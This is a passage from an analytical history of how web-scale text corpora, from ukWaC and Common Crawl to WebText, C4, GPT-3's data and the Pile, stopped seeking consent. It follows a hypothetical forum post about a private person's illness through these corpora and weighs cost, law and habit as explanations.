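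Researchers then had to decide whether to use data that AOL regretted releasing. KDnuggets, a website for data analysts, polled its readers in *Is Analyzing AOL Search Data Ethical?* (2006). Of the 71 who voted, 14% thought any analysis was an invasion of privacy and another 14% saw no need for restrictions. The largest group, 48%, would accept only aggregate analysis without user numbers, and 24% would first remove sensitive searches. Most voters thought public availability alone was not enough to justify unrestricted analysis, though a small poll of interested readers can't represent the profession.

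### "Already public" as an ethical rule

American research regulations give more weight to availability. The main one, the Common Rule, applies to research that the federal government funds or conducts, and many universities extend it to all their research. It protects "human subjects", meaning living people whom a researcher interacts with or holds identifiable private information about. Information counts as private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay confidential. The rule gives a medical record as an example.

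A researcher who copies an open forum does not interact with anyone, and an open post is usually not private information, so the study may not involve human subjects under the federal rule. If the information is identifiable and private, the rule still exempts research on existing records that are "publicly available". In either case, the researcher has no federal duty to obtain consent. A company that takes no federal money does not have to follow the rule, and AOL took none for this purpose.

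The exemption depends on whether people can get the information, regardless of how it became available or who intended that. This rule suits a published memoir, but read literally, it also covers the Enron emails and the AOL queries once others had copied them. Marian Holt may have told one neighbour about her chemotherapy in confidence, but the neighbour's post made that information available to every researcher, so the exemption would cover it too.

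The argument became public in 2008, when sociologists at Harvard released data from the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students at an unnamed college. In *"But the data is already public"* (2010), Michael Zimmer recounts how he identified the college as Harvard from the dataset's public description, without opening the data. The research assistants who had collected the profiles belonged to the same university network, so they may have seen pages that students had hidden from outsiders. The release gave strangers access to information that had been visible to classmates, a change of recipients in Nissenbaum's sense.

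Surveys can test whether people who post in public expect research use. Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, questioned 268 Twitter users. Most had not known that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should need permission. Their discomfort varied greatly with the details of the study. About two-thirds would be uncomfortable if a study used one of their tweets without ever telling them, nearly half if it used their entire Twitter history, and only about a fifth if it analysed one of their tweets together with millions of others.

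That last figure is the best evidence in favour of large corpora, since a collection of billions of words does exactly this. But the respondents were a convenience sample, and they were thinking of studies that report general patterns, not of models that might reproduce a sentence. They were also answering only about research on their own tweets, not on tweets that other people had written about them.

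### A file for keeping crawlers away

Website operators had gained a way to refuse automated visitors more than a decade earlier. In 1993 and 1994, badly written crawlers overwhelmed small web servers with rapid requests or fetched the same pages repeatedly. Some followed links that triggered actions, such as casting a vote. Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran one of the affected servers, proposed a remedy to other developers. They agreed on it in June 1994, and he described it in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (Koster, 1994).

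The owner of a website places a plain text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. A cooperative crawler fetches this file before anything else and looks for instructions addressed to it. For example:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. Those crawlers may copy the whole site except for addresses beginning with "/members/". ExampleBot may not copy anything, because every address on the site begins with a slash. A site with no robots.txt file, or an empty one, is open to all crawlers.

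Koster acknowledged that nobody enforced the standard and that some crawlers might ignore it. Internet engineers did not adopt a formal version until 2022. That version states that the rules are not a form of access control, so a crawler can still reach pages that the rules mark as off limits.

The file also has a narrower purpose than later corpus builders gave it. It tells a crawler which pages not to fetch, to protect the server and keep useless pages out of search indexes. Under the original format, owners could allow search but refuse copying for a corpus only if they knew each crawler by name. A site owner who wrote no rules in 1998 was therefore agreeing at most to a manageable load on the server. Many owners have since used the file to turn away AI crawlers, a use Koster did not have in mind.

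Only the person who controls the site can write the file. Someone who posts on a forum has no say in it, and neither does anyone the post describes, so the file can express at most one of the three claims.

### The web as a free corpus

Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, called the web "a fabulous linguists' playground" and estimated that a single search engine had indexed more than 76 billion words of English in 2001. Linguists had sound scientific reasons for wanting that much text. Most distinct words in the British National Corpus appear fewer than fifty times, too few for reliable statistics. Experiments had also shown that language software kept improving as its training text grew from a million words to a billion.

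They also gave practical reasons. Students could collect a corpus from the web without a budget or the kind of publishing contacts that had helped the British National Corpus. Copyright continued to hold back corpora of the older kind.

A footnote gave two arguments against the legal objection. The first was that researchers could save web pages on their own computers "without any copying", which is hard to accept because saving a page makes a copy. The second was that if a web corpus infringed copyright, search engines were infringing it on a far larger scale. This argument is stronger, since Google was copying most of the web openly and few site owners wanted it to stop. But owners had a reason to tolerate Google, which sent them readers. A corpus sends them no readers, and its makers may give copies to people who keep them after the original page has gone.

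Earlier linguists had expected a corpus to be a planned sample of a language. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette also proposed a looser definition, "a collection of texts", and left the question of whether the collection was good until somebody had a use for it.

### Ten days on British websites

The WaCky project, a group based mainly at the University of Bologna, used this approach to build corpora of English (ukWaC), German and Italian, each containing between 1.5 and 2 billion words. Baroni, Bernardini and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *The WaCky Wide Web*.

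The team began with 2,000 pairs of words, many drawn at random from the mid-frequency vocabulary of the British National Corpus. They sent each pair to a search engine and kept at most ten results, which gave 6,528 web addresses. The random pairs were meant to return a wide variety of pages, whereas a single common word would mostly have returned company home pages. A crawler then followed links from these addresses for ten days, staying on addresses ending in ".uk", and collected 351 gigabytes of raw data.

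Software then reduced the material in several steps:

1. It kept only ordinary web pages of between 5 and 200 kilobytes, since smaller pages seldom contain much text and larger ones tend to be lists.
2. It dropped every page that had an exact duplicate, including the original, because most such pages were error messages or standard notices.
3. It cut menus, advertisements and other boilerplate by looking for the stretch of each page with the fewest formatting codes.
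4. It discarded pages with too few common words such as "the" and "of", which are a good sign of connected prose, and pages with many terms typical of pornography.
5. It compared short sequences of words across the remaining 5.69 million pages and removed near-duplicates.

The filters removed over 96% of what the crawler had collected, leaving about 12 gigabytes of text in 2.69 million documents. None of them screened for names, addresses or illnesses. Even the pornography filter served a linguistic purpose, because such pages often contained strings of keywords meant to fool search engines. A forum post about a neighbour's chemotherapy would have passed every filter if the page was long enough, because it is connected English prose.

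Baroni and colleagues argued that contacting millions of rights holders for permission was not feasible. At one minute each, 2.69 million requests would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work. Even writing one letter per site would have been too much for a handful of academics. But the argument holds only if the corpus had to be that large. The same team could have asked the owners of a few thousand pages and made a smaller corpus, though it would have lacked the rare words that had led them to use the web.

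Instead of asking permission, they had the crawler obey robots.txt and let anyone ask for removal afterwards. WaCky's download page, *Corpora*, includes the line "If you want your webpage to be removed from our corpora, please contact us." In 1991, the British National Corpus had left out publishers who ignored its letter. Website owners now had to refuse if they wanted to be left out, and WaCky included those who ignored the project or had never heard of it.

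The offer was easier to use than the one for the Enron emails because each document in ukWaC includes its web address, so owners could search for their sites. But the offer was addressed to people with a "webpage", and Marian Holt didn't have one.

Web crawling also changed the order of work. Designers of earlier corpora decided how much fiction, news or conversation they wanted before collecting it. The WaCky team could choose the starting words and filters but not the pages, and they acknowledged that they had to examine the contents after collection. *Introducing and evaluating ukWaC, a very large web-derived corpus of English* (Ferraresi, Zanchetta and colleagues, 2008) does this by comparing ukWaC's vocabulary with that of the British National Corpus. Words related to computers, education and public services were more typical of ukWaC, while words associated with fiction and conversation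 were more typical of the older corpus.

This was a sensible way to learn what kinds of text the crawl had found, but it revealed much less about the people in those texts. A list of unusually frequent words doesn't show that one page among 2.69 million gives somebody's diagnosis. The editors of the Brown Corpus had read their 500 samples and could have cut a passage that worried them. Compilers of crawled corpora inspected the text after collecting it instead of selecting it beforehand, and they could only ever inspect a small part of it.

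### Common Crawl

WaCky's crawls ended when the corpora were finished, but Common Crawl was meant to continue indefinitely. Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who had sold an advertising company to Google, founded the nonprofit in 2007 because he thought small firms and researchers needed a copy of the web, which only a few large search companies then had. From 2012, Amazon hosted the archive for free, so a student could process billions of pages without running a crawler.

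Common Crawl's stated rules resemble WaCky's. The crawler identifies itself as CCBot, reads a site's robots.txt before copying pages, and slows down if the file sets a delay. A site's owner can block CCBot by name with two lines in that file. Rights holders can send a copyright complaint about material already in the archive. Common Crawl does not vouch for the content, and its terms of use make users responsible for respecting other people's rights in it.

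The last rule moves the decision about permission to whoever downloads the data, who knows even less about the pages than the organisation that crawled them. It also leaves site owners unable to foresee what they are allowing. An owner who admitted CCBot in 2010 might have expected an academic study or a new search engine. By 2015, other researchers were copying whole works from single sites, including some 11,000 self-published e-books for BookCorpus. The owner could not have known from CCBot's visit whether a page would end up in a similar collection.

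The British National Corpus had promised publishers a register of everyone who received their texts. Shaoul's group still asked people to give their name, organisation and intended use before downloading the Usenet corpus. Common Crawl let anyone take the data without signing up, so it could not have given a website owner a list of the people who held copies.

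## Pretraining corpora stop asking, 2018 to 2021

Common Crawl's archive was free, but much of it was gibberish, menus and error messages. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, tried it for their language model GPT-2 and found the quality too low. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they wanted pages people had already judged worth reading, but that checking a whole crawl by hand would have cost too much. So they relied on Reddit, a discussion site whose members post links and vote on them.

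The team collected every page outside Reddit that was linked from a Reddit post with a score of at least three, which gave 45 million links. They extracted the text, left out links made after December 2017, and removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles. After further cleaning, they had slightly over eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText.

The score showed whether Reddit's members had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Anyone can post a link to anyone's page, so the score did not show whether the page's author wanted more readers. The rule could also favor pages that mocked people over pages that mentioned them harmlessly. A thread about walking Marian Holt's dog would probably never have reached Reddit, but a thread making fun of her might have scored highly there.

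Radford and colleagues print a few sentences from WebText to show that ordinary pages contain translations. One sentence, apparently from a news report, quotes a "now-deleted post" by a named candidate in a Canadian election. Journalists have good reason to quote what candidates write, but WebText's rule would also have admitted a page quoting a private person's deleted post.

The paper gives WebText's selection rule and size, but its description of the dataset does not mention permission or personal information. OpenWebText2, a project that rebuilt the corpus from Reddit links, calls the final cleaning "undisclosed" in its *WebText Background*. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the dataset or the full model, because people might use such models to produce deceptive or abusive text.

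Three months later, OpenAI released 250,000 of the documents, about 3% of WebText, to help researchers detect machine-written text. The download page gives an email address for anyone who believes their work is in WebText and wants it removed. Writers could look for their work in the released 3% but could not check the rest. Like WaCky's offer to website owners, the removal offer was of little use to people whom others had written about.

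### One page through C4's filters

For *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google went back to Common Crawl, cleaned the text from April 2019 with fixed rules, and called the result the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Suppose the crawler copied the neighbourhood forum that month. The page has a menu, the post about Marian Holt and several replies, with a user name and date above each message.

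One rule kept only lines that ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. This removes the menu, user names and dates, which have no end punctuation. Marian Holt's name stays because it is inside a sentence. Another rule dropped lines of fewer than three words, which removes the reply "Poor Marian!" but keeps "Tell her I can do Thursdays." The page also needed at least five sentences, which a thread with several replies would have.

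Other rules removed any page that contained a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a word from a public list of obscene terms. If one neighbour had used such a word about the hospital's parking charges, the whole thread would have been removed, including the news of the chemotherapy. Dodge and colleagues' document counts with and without the obscene-word rule differ by about 30 million pages.

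The team then kept the page only if language-detection software gave at least a 99% probability that it was in English. When the same three sentences appeared more than once in the dataset, the team kept one copy, so C4 would contain the post only once even if the forum also offered a printable version of the thread.

The filtered thread therefore keeps Marian Holt's name, house number and illness but loses the name of the person who wrote about her. The punctuation rule is probably one reason so many pages in C4 have no named author. None of the rules checked for personal information, although a pattern that matches email addresses is not much harder to write than a test for curly brackets.

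Raffel and colleagues published the rules, the month of the crawl and a program for rebuilding the corpus. This was more than OpenAI had done, but running the program cost thousands of dollars until Dodge and colleagues posted a copy that anyone could download. In describing C4, Raffel and colleagues did not discuss permission, though they mentioned an earlier web corpus limited to pages with Creative Commons licences, which they had passed over as too narrow in scope.

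### GPT-3 and its unnamed books

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, used both methods. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the team downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes. The main filter, described in the course notes for Stanford CS324, a class on large language models, was a classifier trained to tell WebText pages from ordinary crawled pages. The team was more likely to keep pages that resembled WebText, so Reddit users' votes influenced the selection even of pages that had never been posted on Reddit.

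The team added English Wikipedia and an extended version of WebText. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, describe this version as 20.3 million documents from links posted up to October 2018. The last two additions were Books1 and Books2, which together contained 67 billion tokens and supplied about 16% of the text processed during GPT-3's training.

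The GPT-3 paper describes Books1 and Books2 as "two internet-based books corpora" and does not give the books' titles, authors or origin. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI had still not released them. A publisher therefore could not check whether Books2 contained its novels. The British National Corpus, by contrast, had listed even a set of charity leaflets by publisher, date and length.

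OpenAI's page for GPT-3 does offer statistics on the languages in the training text and samples of passages that also appear in standard tests. The team had searched the corpus for test questions, because a model that has already seen the questions will get a misleadingly high score. A bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team could therefore look for particular kinds of text when it had a reason to, but the cost of retraining would have made it hard to honour an objection that arrived after training.

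### The Pile's table of consent

EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, wanted a public alternative. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 22 datasets into *The Pile*, an 825-gibibyte corpus that includes medical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles, a filtered part of Common Crawl and the Enron emails. They wrote that nobody who had built a dataset for very large language models had seriously documented it, and that the GPT-3 paper discussed the ethics of the model but not of its training data.

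They generally documented troubling material instead of removing it, because what counts as suitable text depends on the application. They measured topics, profanity, and bias about gender, religion and race, but did not count names, addresses or identity numbers, which later auditors found in large quantities. They did discuss consent, which the papers describing WebText, C4 and the GPT-3 data had not done.

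Gao and colleagues believed that the law does not usually require an author's permission for training. They added that many people nevertheless see asking as a moral obligation. To describe what they had done, they defined three levels of availability:

- Data is public if it is "freely and readily available on the internet". This excludes anything behind a paywall, and anything that people can get only with difficulty, for example through a torrent (a file-sharing network) or the dark web.
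- Data complies with terms of service if the builder is known to have obtained and used it in a way that the host's terms allow.
- Data has authorial consent if the original authors agreed to its use, or if a reasonable person could not assume that nobody would use it for purposes such as research.

They also treated ambiguous or unknown consent as no consent. They judged all 22 datasets to be public. The table below groups the datasets by the other two judgements and gives each group's total share of the training mix.

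| Judgement by Gao and colleagues | Datasets | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with terms of service and has authorial consent | PubMed Central, ArXiv, FreeLaw, Stack Exchange, USPTO Backgrounds, PubMed Abstracts, Wikipedia, DM Mathematics, Ubuntu IRC, EuroParl, PhilPapers, NIH ExPorter | 46.4% |
| Complies with terms of service only | Pile-CC (from Common Crawl), GitHub, Project Gutenberg, HackerNews, Enron Emails | 28.6% |
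| Neither | Books3, OpenWebText2, OpenSubtitles, BookCorpus2, YouTube Subtitles | 25.0% |

So a quarter of the mix failed both tests by its makers' own account. Publishing this was unusually honest, but several of the judgements are doubtful. Books3 is a copy of the books on Bibliotik, a private torrent site, and it met the definition of public data only because somebody had posted a copy on the open web. The paper's text also contradicts its table by saying that the use of Books3 and OpenSubtitles complied with the host's terms, though it adds that the host had no right to post the material.

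Pile-CC passes the terms-of-service test and OpenWebText2 fails it, though both consist of pages from all over the web. This is probably because the "host" of Pile-CC is Common Crawl, which lets people download its archive, while the OpenWebText2 team fetched its pages from the websites themselves. If so, the same page could fail when a builder copied it directly and pass when Common Crawl had copied it first, though its owner had not agreed to anything in either case.

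Gao and colleagues also wrote that the people in the Enron emails knew about the dataset, even though they had no chance to consent. Most former employees may have known, but it is hardly likely that all the outsiders who had written to them did.

The consent column concerns only authors. FreeLaw, a collection of American court opinions, gets full marks because judges publish their opinions for anyone to use. The opinions also describe other people's divorces, debts and crimes, often naming the people involved. The table records the claims of the host and the writer but not those of the person described, so it would leave out Marian Holt too.

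Lack of consent did not keep any source out of the Pile either. The paper lists three sources that the team rejected for reasons other than size or language. The team left out the US Congressional Record because of its racist passages. They scraped erotic stories from the website Literotica but then dropped them, partly because of their stereotypes. They also left out fan fiction, whose writers keep their copyright, because other text was easier to get.

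### Whether the extra copies did harm

Gao and colleagues defended including the five datasets that had failed. They wrote that all five were already in wide use and that researchers had published four of them. Gao and colleagues had made the fifth, YouTube Subtitles, with a popular unofficial tool. They had also processed the text, and particular files were hard to pick out of the Pile. They concluded that their use of the data did not significantly increase the harm that earlier publication had done.

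This is a reasonable argument about piracy. Anyone who wanted a free copy of a novel could get one more easily elsewhere than by searching hundreds of gigabytes of plain text, so one more plain-text copy probably cost few authors a sale.

It is much less convincing as an account of what was already public. The paper lists OpenWebText2 and BookCorpus2 among the datasets it introduces. BookCorpus2 has 17,868 self-published books, nearly 7,000 more than the original BookCorpus. Books3 had appeared earlier in 2020, but Shawn Presser, who released it, is one of the Pile's authors. So of the five datasets, only OpenSubtitles had clearly circulated widely for years without the team's help.

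The argument is also about the wrong harm. Many authors object less to another pirated copy than to a company building a product from their books. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), which studies how to tell whether a model has trained on a given document, reports that Books3 contains around 200,000 books, most published in the previous twenty years, and that BloombergGPT and Meta's LLaMA were trained on them. The Pile made Books3 easier to use by packaging it with 21 other datasets, ready for training, though companies might have found it without the Pile.

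The difficulty of finding a particular file in the Pile hinders pirates, but also an author who wants to check whether their book is there. It offers hardly any protection for personal information, because a model trained on the Pile processes every file, and its users can extract a passage without knowing which file it came from.

The same reasoning can also be used to justify every later copy, since each copy makes the dataset more widespread. An author who objected at the start would have a weaker case after each one, despite never having agreed to any of them.

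### What asking would have cost

The WaCky team had already given the simplest explanation for the change, which is that there were too many people to ask. The table below assumes one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year. Its figure of 8,000 samples for the British National Corpus is a high estimate. The Pile's document count comes from Subramani and colleagues.

| Corpus | Documents | Time for one person |
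|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 8,000 | 133 hours |
| ukWaC | 2.69 million | 22 years |
| WebText | 8 million | 67 years |
| The Pile | 211 million | 1,755 years |
| C4 | 365 million | 3,040 years |

A minute is far too short for the correspondence of 1991, when a publisher might reply that somebody else held the rights, though it is too long for software that sends emails automatically. But software could not have found addresses for most of the people who wrote C4's pages, and somebody would have had to handle the replies. If one page in a hundred had brought a reply that took five minutes to handle, the replies alone would have taken about 150 years of work.

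A large company could pay for 67 years of clerical work, which a hundred people could finish in eight months, but it would not pay for 3,040 years of it to make one research dataset. At C4's size, cost is therefore reason enough not to ask each author. The choice of that size needs a separate explanation, as it did with ukWaC.

A developer could also have contacted websites instead of individual authors. The Pile contains 15.6 million documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Asking about each document would take 130 years, but the company publishes all of its users' contributions for download, so a single decision by the company covered them all. The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times are well represented in C4, and writing to a newspaper is no harder than writing to the publishers who replied to the British National Corpus project.

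That would have left out many small sites, each of which takes as much work to contact as a large one. It would also have left unresolved the claims of the writers and of people like Marian Holt. Gao and colleagues point out that people seldom read terms of service, and that following a site's terms does not mean its authors have consented.

Cost also doesn't explain why the builders skipped simple precautions such as removing email addresses or phone numbers, which they could have done without writing to anyone. C4's builders wrote rules for curly brackets and "lorem ipsum", so they were willing to filter out small nuisances they noticed.

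### Reasons other than cost

More text makes better models, so developers had a strong reason to collect as much as they could. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's errors fall smoothly as model size, training text and computing power grow. Radford and colleagues reported that even their largest model had not learned everything it could from WebText. According to GenLaw, efforts to build responsibly sourced, hand-curated datasets could not keep up with demand.

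Teams in these years collected more text than they used. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, with about 500 billion available. Its training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but repeated Wikipedia more than three times, because OpenAI considered Wikipedia better. The standard model in the C4 paper was trained on about 34 billion tokens, a fraction of that corpus.

The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. Gao and colleagues trained identical models on 40-gigabyte samples of the Pile and of raw Common Crawl, and the Pile model did better on two standard tests. On one, it correctly predicted the last word of a passage 50.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the raw Common Crawl model. A model trained on a cleaned version of Common Crawl scored 49.7%, so careful filtering of web pages worked nearly as well on that test.

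The twelve Pile datasets with authorial consent come to about 320 gigabytes, eight times the size of WebText. A team that accepted the Pile's judgements about consent could therefore have trained a model of GPT-2's size on these datasets alone. The training data would have included a great deal of medicine, law and programming, but much less fiction, news and everyday conversation. That would have been a real loss to anyone who wanted a general model, so the builders gave up consent for variety at least as much as for quantity.

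Building a general model makes informed consent difficult, because whoever asks for it cannot describe the uses in advance. The volunteers who recorded conversations for the British National Corpus signed a form that named the uses. Radford and colleagues wanted to "avoid making assumptions about the tasks to be performed ahead of time", since the point of GPT-2 was that it might learn tasks nobody had planned.

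Not knowing how a model would be used is a better excuse for lacking consent than for lacking permission. A publisher can license a text for any purpose, and in 1991 publishers granted rights for as long as copyright lasted, based on a rather general list of products. OpenAI could have told rights holders that it was training a text-prediction program whose uses were still unknown. Some would have refused, but asking is presumably meant to give them that choice.

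Many developers may have believed that copying was legal. Of the four teams, only Gao and colleagues set out the reasoning when describing their data. They relied on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. They argued that their use was non-commercial, that it turned books into something nobody would read as a book, and that they needed complete texts because language models learn from connections between distant passages. They admitted that they could not tell exactly which of their texts were in copyright.

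The Pile paper overstates one part of its fair use argument. The 1984 Supreme Court decision it cites, on home video recording, presumed non-commercial copying to be fair, but a rights holder can try to rebut that presumption. A company that downloads the Pile to train a commercial product also cannot rely on the non-commercial purpose of the people who made it. Optimism about the law was still understandable, because in 2015 Google had won a decade-long dispute over scanning copyrighted books, but fair use is a defense only against copyright claims.

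Secrecy is a good explanation for Books2, but a poor one for the other corpora. Competitors could learn from a list of sources, and rights holders could sue over it. OpenAI gave neither reason in 2019, when it cited misuse. The practice of withholding sources spread. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 came with no information about their training data. But Google described how it made C4, and EleutherAI released the Pile publicly, and neither team asked permission from the people who wrote the web pages it used.

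Habit is harder to prove, but it best fits the evidence that cost does not explain. By 2019 other researchers had been building language tools from Common Crawl for years, and Raffel and colleagues cite several of them. *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from CommonCrawl* (2017) states that its aim is to "make access to web-scale corpora a commodity", and people who buy a commodity do not normally ask where each part of it came from.

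Dataset builders also took their filters from earlier work. Raffel and colleagues say that previous projects inspired theirs, and those projects had filtered for language, short lines and repeated text. Baack finds that the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl often focus on removing pornography and boilerplate. Common Crawl deliberately removes very little, because it holds that users can do more with uncurated data. It keeps hate speech, for example, because some researchers study it. Common Crawl and the dataset builders could each reasonably think that somebody else would deal with personal information, and a builder who copied the usual filters would not notice that none of them removed it.

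GenLaw points out that such norms "are not technical requirements", and some later projects asked for consent or used only licensed text. But a norm that is easy to change can still last for years if the people who follow it are not harmed by it.

### Photographs of faces

For a comparison outside language research, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019 in *About Face*. The datasets contained 145 million images of about 17.7 million people. The average dataset had 2,032 images before 1996, 11,250 from 1996 to 2006, 46,308 between 2007 and 2014, and 2.6 million after that.

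Early face-recognition researchers hired photographers and recruited sitters, and their papers often mention the sitters' consent. The American government spent $6.5 million on one such collection, FERET, which grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people over 15 photography sessions between 1993 and 1996. Later researchers took photographs from search engines, Flickr and YouTube. Raji and Fried write that it then "became unmanageable to obtain subject consent".

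The history of face datasets only partly supports the cost explanation. Consent declined as the datasets grew, but the move to web images began with a small one. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the first dataset of unposed faces from the web, appeared in 2007 with just over 13,000 images, slightly fewer than FERET, for which people had sat in person. Its makers used the web because they wanted natural lighting, poses and expressions, much as OpenAI wanted varied text. The enormous collections came seven years later, when a new kind of model could use them and taking pictures from the web was already normal.

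Some builders also didn't get consent when asking would have been easy. Researchers recorded several datasets with cameras they had set up in a café, on a campus or in a public square, where they could have put up a sign or spoken to people. Since size can't explain these cases, a more likely reason is that people behave differently when they know about a camera, which had also tempted linguists to record in secret.

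Raji and Fried describe these practices but don't count how many datasets had consent in each period, so their survey can show the order of events but not how closely consent tracked dataset size. Faces also differ from text because whoever collects a photograph can plainly see its subject, whereas C4's developers could process Marian Holt's thread without knowing that she existed.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data for studying bias, reports that researchers often treated a Creative Commons licence on a picture as settling copyright, consent and ethics, although such a licence normally comes from the photographer, not the people pictured. The survey also found that medical datasets, such as the one from the Framingham heart study, were typically careful about informed consent, which medical researchers have been expected to obtain for decades.

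## Datasheets and the attempt to restore documentation, 2018 to 2026

Machine learning had no standard form for describing a dataset when OpenAI and Google built WebText and C4, although two groups of researchers had each proposed one. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman suggested that anyone releasing a language dataset should include a data statement. According to *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021), a data statement describes the basic demographics and location of the people whose language the dataset contains, and the population that the dataset should represent. A developer can then see, for instance, that a system trained on young Americans' posts may do badly with older people's. Because a data statement covers only the people who wrote or spoke the words, it would describe Marian Holt's neighbour but not Holt herself.

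Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote a set of questions for the makers of any dataset to answer in a similar sheet. They advised reading all the questions before collecting any data, because an awkward one might lead makers to change their plans.

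Several of the datasheet questions concern the people in the data. Makers should say whether they collected the data from those people directly or from another source, such as a website. If they notified people, they should give the exact wording of the notice. If people consented, makers should give the wording they agreed to and say whether they can later withdraw consent, entirely or for certain uses. Makers should also explain whether a reader could identify anyone, directly or by combining the dataset with other data, and whether it contains sensitive details such as health, religion or finances. The letter and form that the British National Corpus gave its volunteers would have supplied most of these answers, at least for the people who carried the recorders.

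Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for people who make datasets and people who choose which ones to use. They mention the people whose information is in the data only among others who might find a datasheet valuable.

### The questions applied to a web crawl

The table below applies these questions to a crawled corpus such as C4. The last row comes from data statements and the others from datasheets.

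| Question | Answer for a crawled corpus | How the makers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the data come directly from the people concerned? | No, from websites | They already know |
| Did the makers notify them? | No | They already know |
| Did the people consent? | The makers asked nobody | They already know |
| Can people who consented withdraw? | Does not apply | They already know |
| Can a reader identify individuals from the text? | Yes | One example proves it, but estimating the number takes sampling or detection software |
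| Does it contain sensitive information? | Yes | As above |
| Does it contain confidential information? | Almost certainly | Sampling finds obvious cases, but a page seldom shows whether its writer broke a confidence |
| Can a reader identify people by combining the text with other data? | Yes, in some cases | They cannot find out how many, because it depends on what other data the reader has |
| What are the writers' basic demographics? | Mostly unknown | They cannot find out, because most pages do not give them |

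The questions about notice and consent are the easiest, since dataset makers can answer them without reading the pages they collected. Gebru and colleagues ask about withdrawal only if people consented, and tell makers to leave out questions that do not apply. The maker of a crawl can therefore skip the withdrawal question because nobody consented, although people who never consented have more reason to want their information removed.

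Sampling gives good estimates of how often common content appears, but poor estimates for rare content. Suppose that one page in 10,000 reveals a named private person's illness. A random sample of 1,000 pages would have about a 90% chance of containing no such page, yet C4 would contain roughly 36,500 of them. Even if a researcher found the post in which Marian Holt's neighbour told people she was ill, it would not show whether she minded.

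### Documentation debt

Most of the influential datasets already existed when researchers began to take these forms seriously. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues called the resulting backlog "documentation debt". Developers had trained popular models on datasets so poorly documented that other people could hardly understand or reproduce them. Documenting a dataset gets harder with time, because web pages disappear and the makers forget what they did or move to other jobs.

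"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) recommended budgeting for documentation when planning a dataset, and collecting no more than the budget could cover. The obvious objection is that nobody could build a competitive model this way. If it took ten minutes to establish each page's author, date and permission, a company that paid for 100 years of clerical work could document 1.2 million pages, about a third of one percent of C4. Since models improve with more text, a developer who kept to this limit would lose to one who ignored it.

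The objection is sound if every page needs its own entry, as every text did in the Brown Corpus, but weaker if one entry can cover a whole source, as it could for Stack Exchange. Dataset makers would then tend to leave out small websites. The objection is also about competition, so it would be much weaker if the same limit applied to every developer.

At the other extreme, makers could treat a few automatically generated statistics as documentation. The limit would then hardly restrict anyone, since a computer can count the words in almost any collection. Gebru and colleagues had ruled this out for datasheets, which they wanted people to fill in by hand so that makers would think about what they were doing.

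### Repairs to BookCorpus, C4 and the Pile

BookCorpus was small enough for two people to examine. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had collected it to help match film dialogue with passages in books, and other teams then used it to train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. The makers had described it in a short paragraph and six statistics, and later took it offline. For *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) got the files through a security flaw in the makers' website, reported the flaw, and worked through every question on the datasheet.

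The makers had reported 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones, because 2,930 appeared more than once, a few of them five times. Another 98 files were empty. All the books came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books, and were free at the time.

Some of the free books carried notices that restricted copying. A sentence stating that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appears 111 times, and another with much the same meaning appears 109 times. A request that readers who had not bought the book return to Smashwords and get their own copy appears 788 times. The collection is full of duplicates, so fewer books carry the notices than these counts suggest. Still, the makers of the collection would have seen them if they had read the opening pages of a few dozen books. Bandy and Vincent also matched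 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 now cost money, so their authors had changed the terms after the books were copied.

Their summary lists "Author Consent" as "None". In 2016, a Guardian journalist had told some of the books' authors about BookCorpus, and one replied that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

The effort of contacting the authors is a poor excuse for not asking their consent. Bandy and Vincent estimated that about 3,490 people had written the books, though their calculation transposes two digits and the correct result is about 3,200. The files that the team from Toronto and MIT was copying gave it a list of these people and, in many cases, an email address they had included for readers. At five minutes for each message, one person could have contacted 3,200 authors in about seven weeks.

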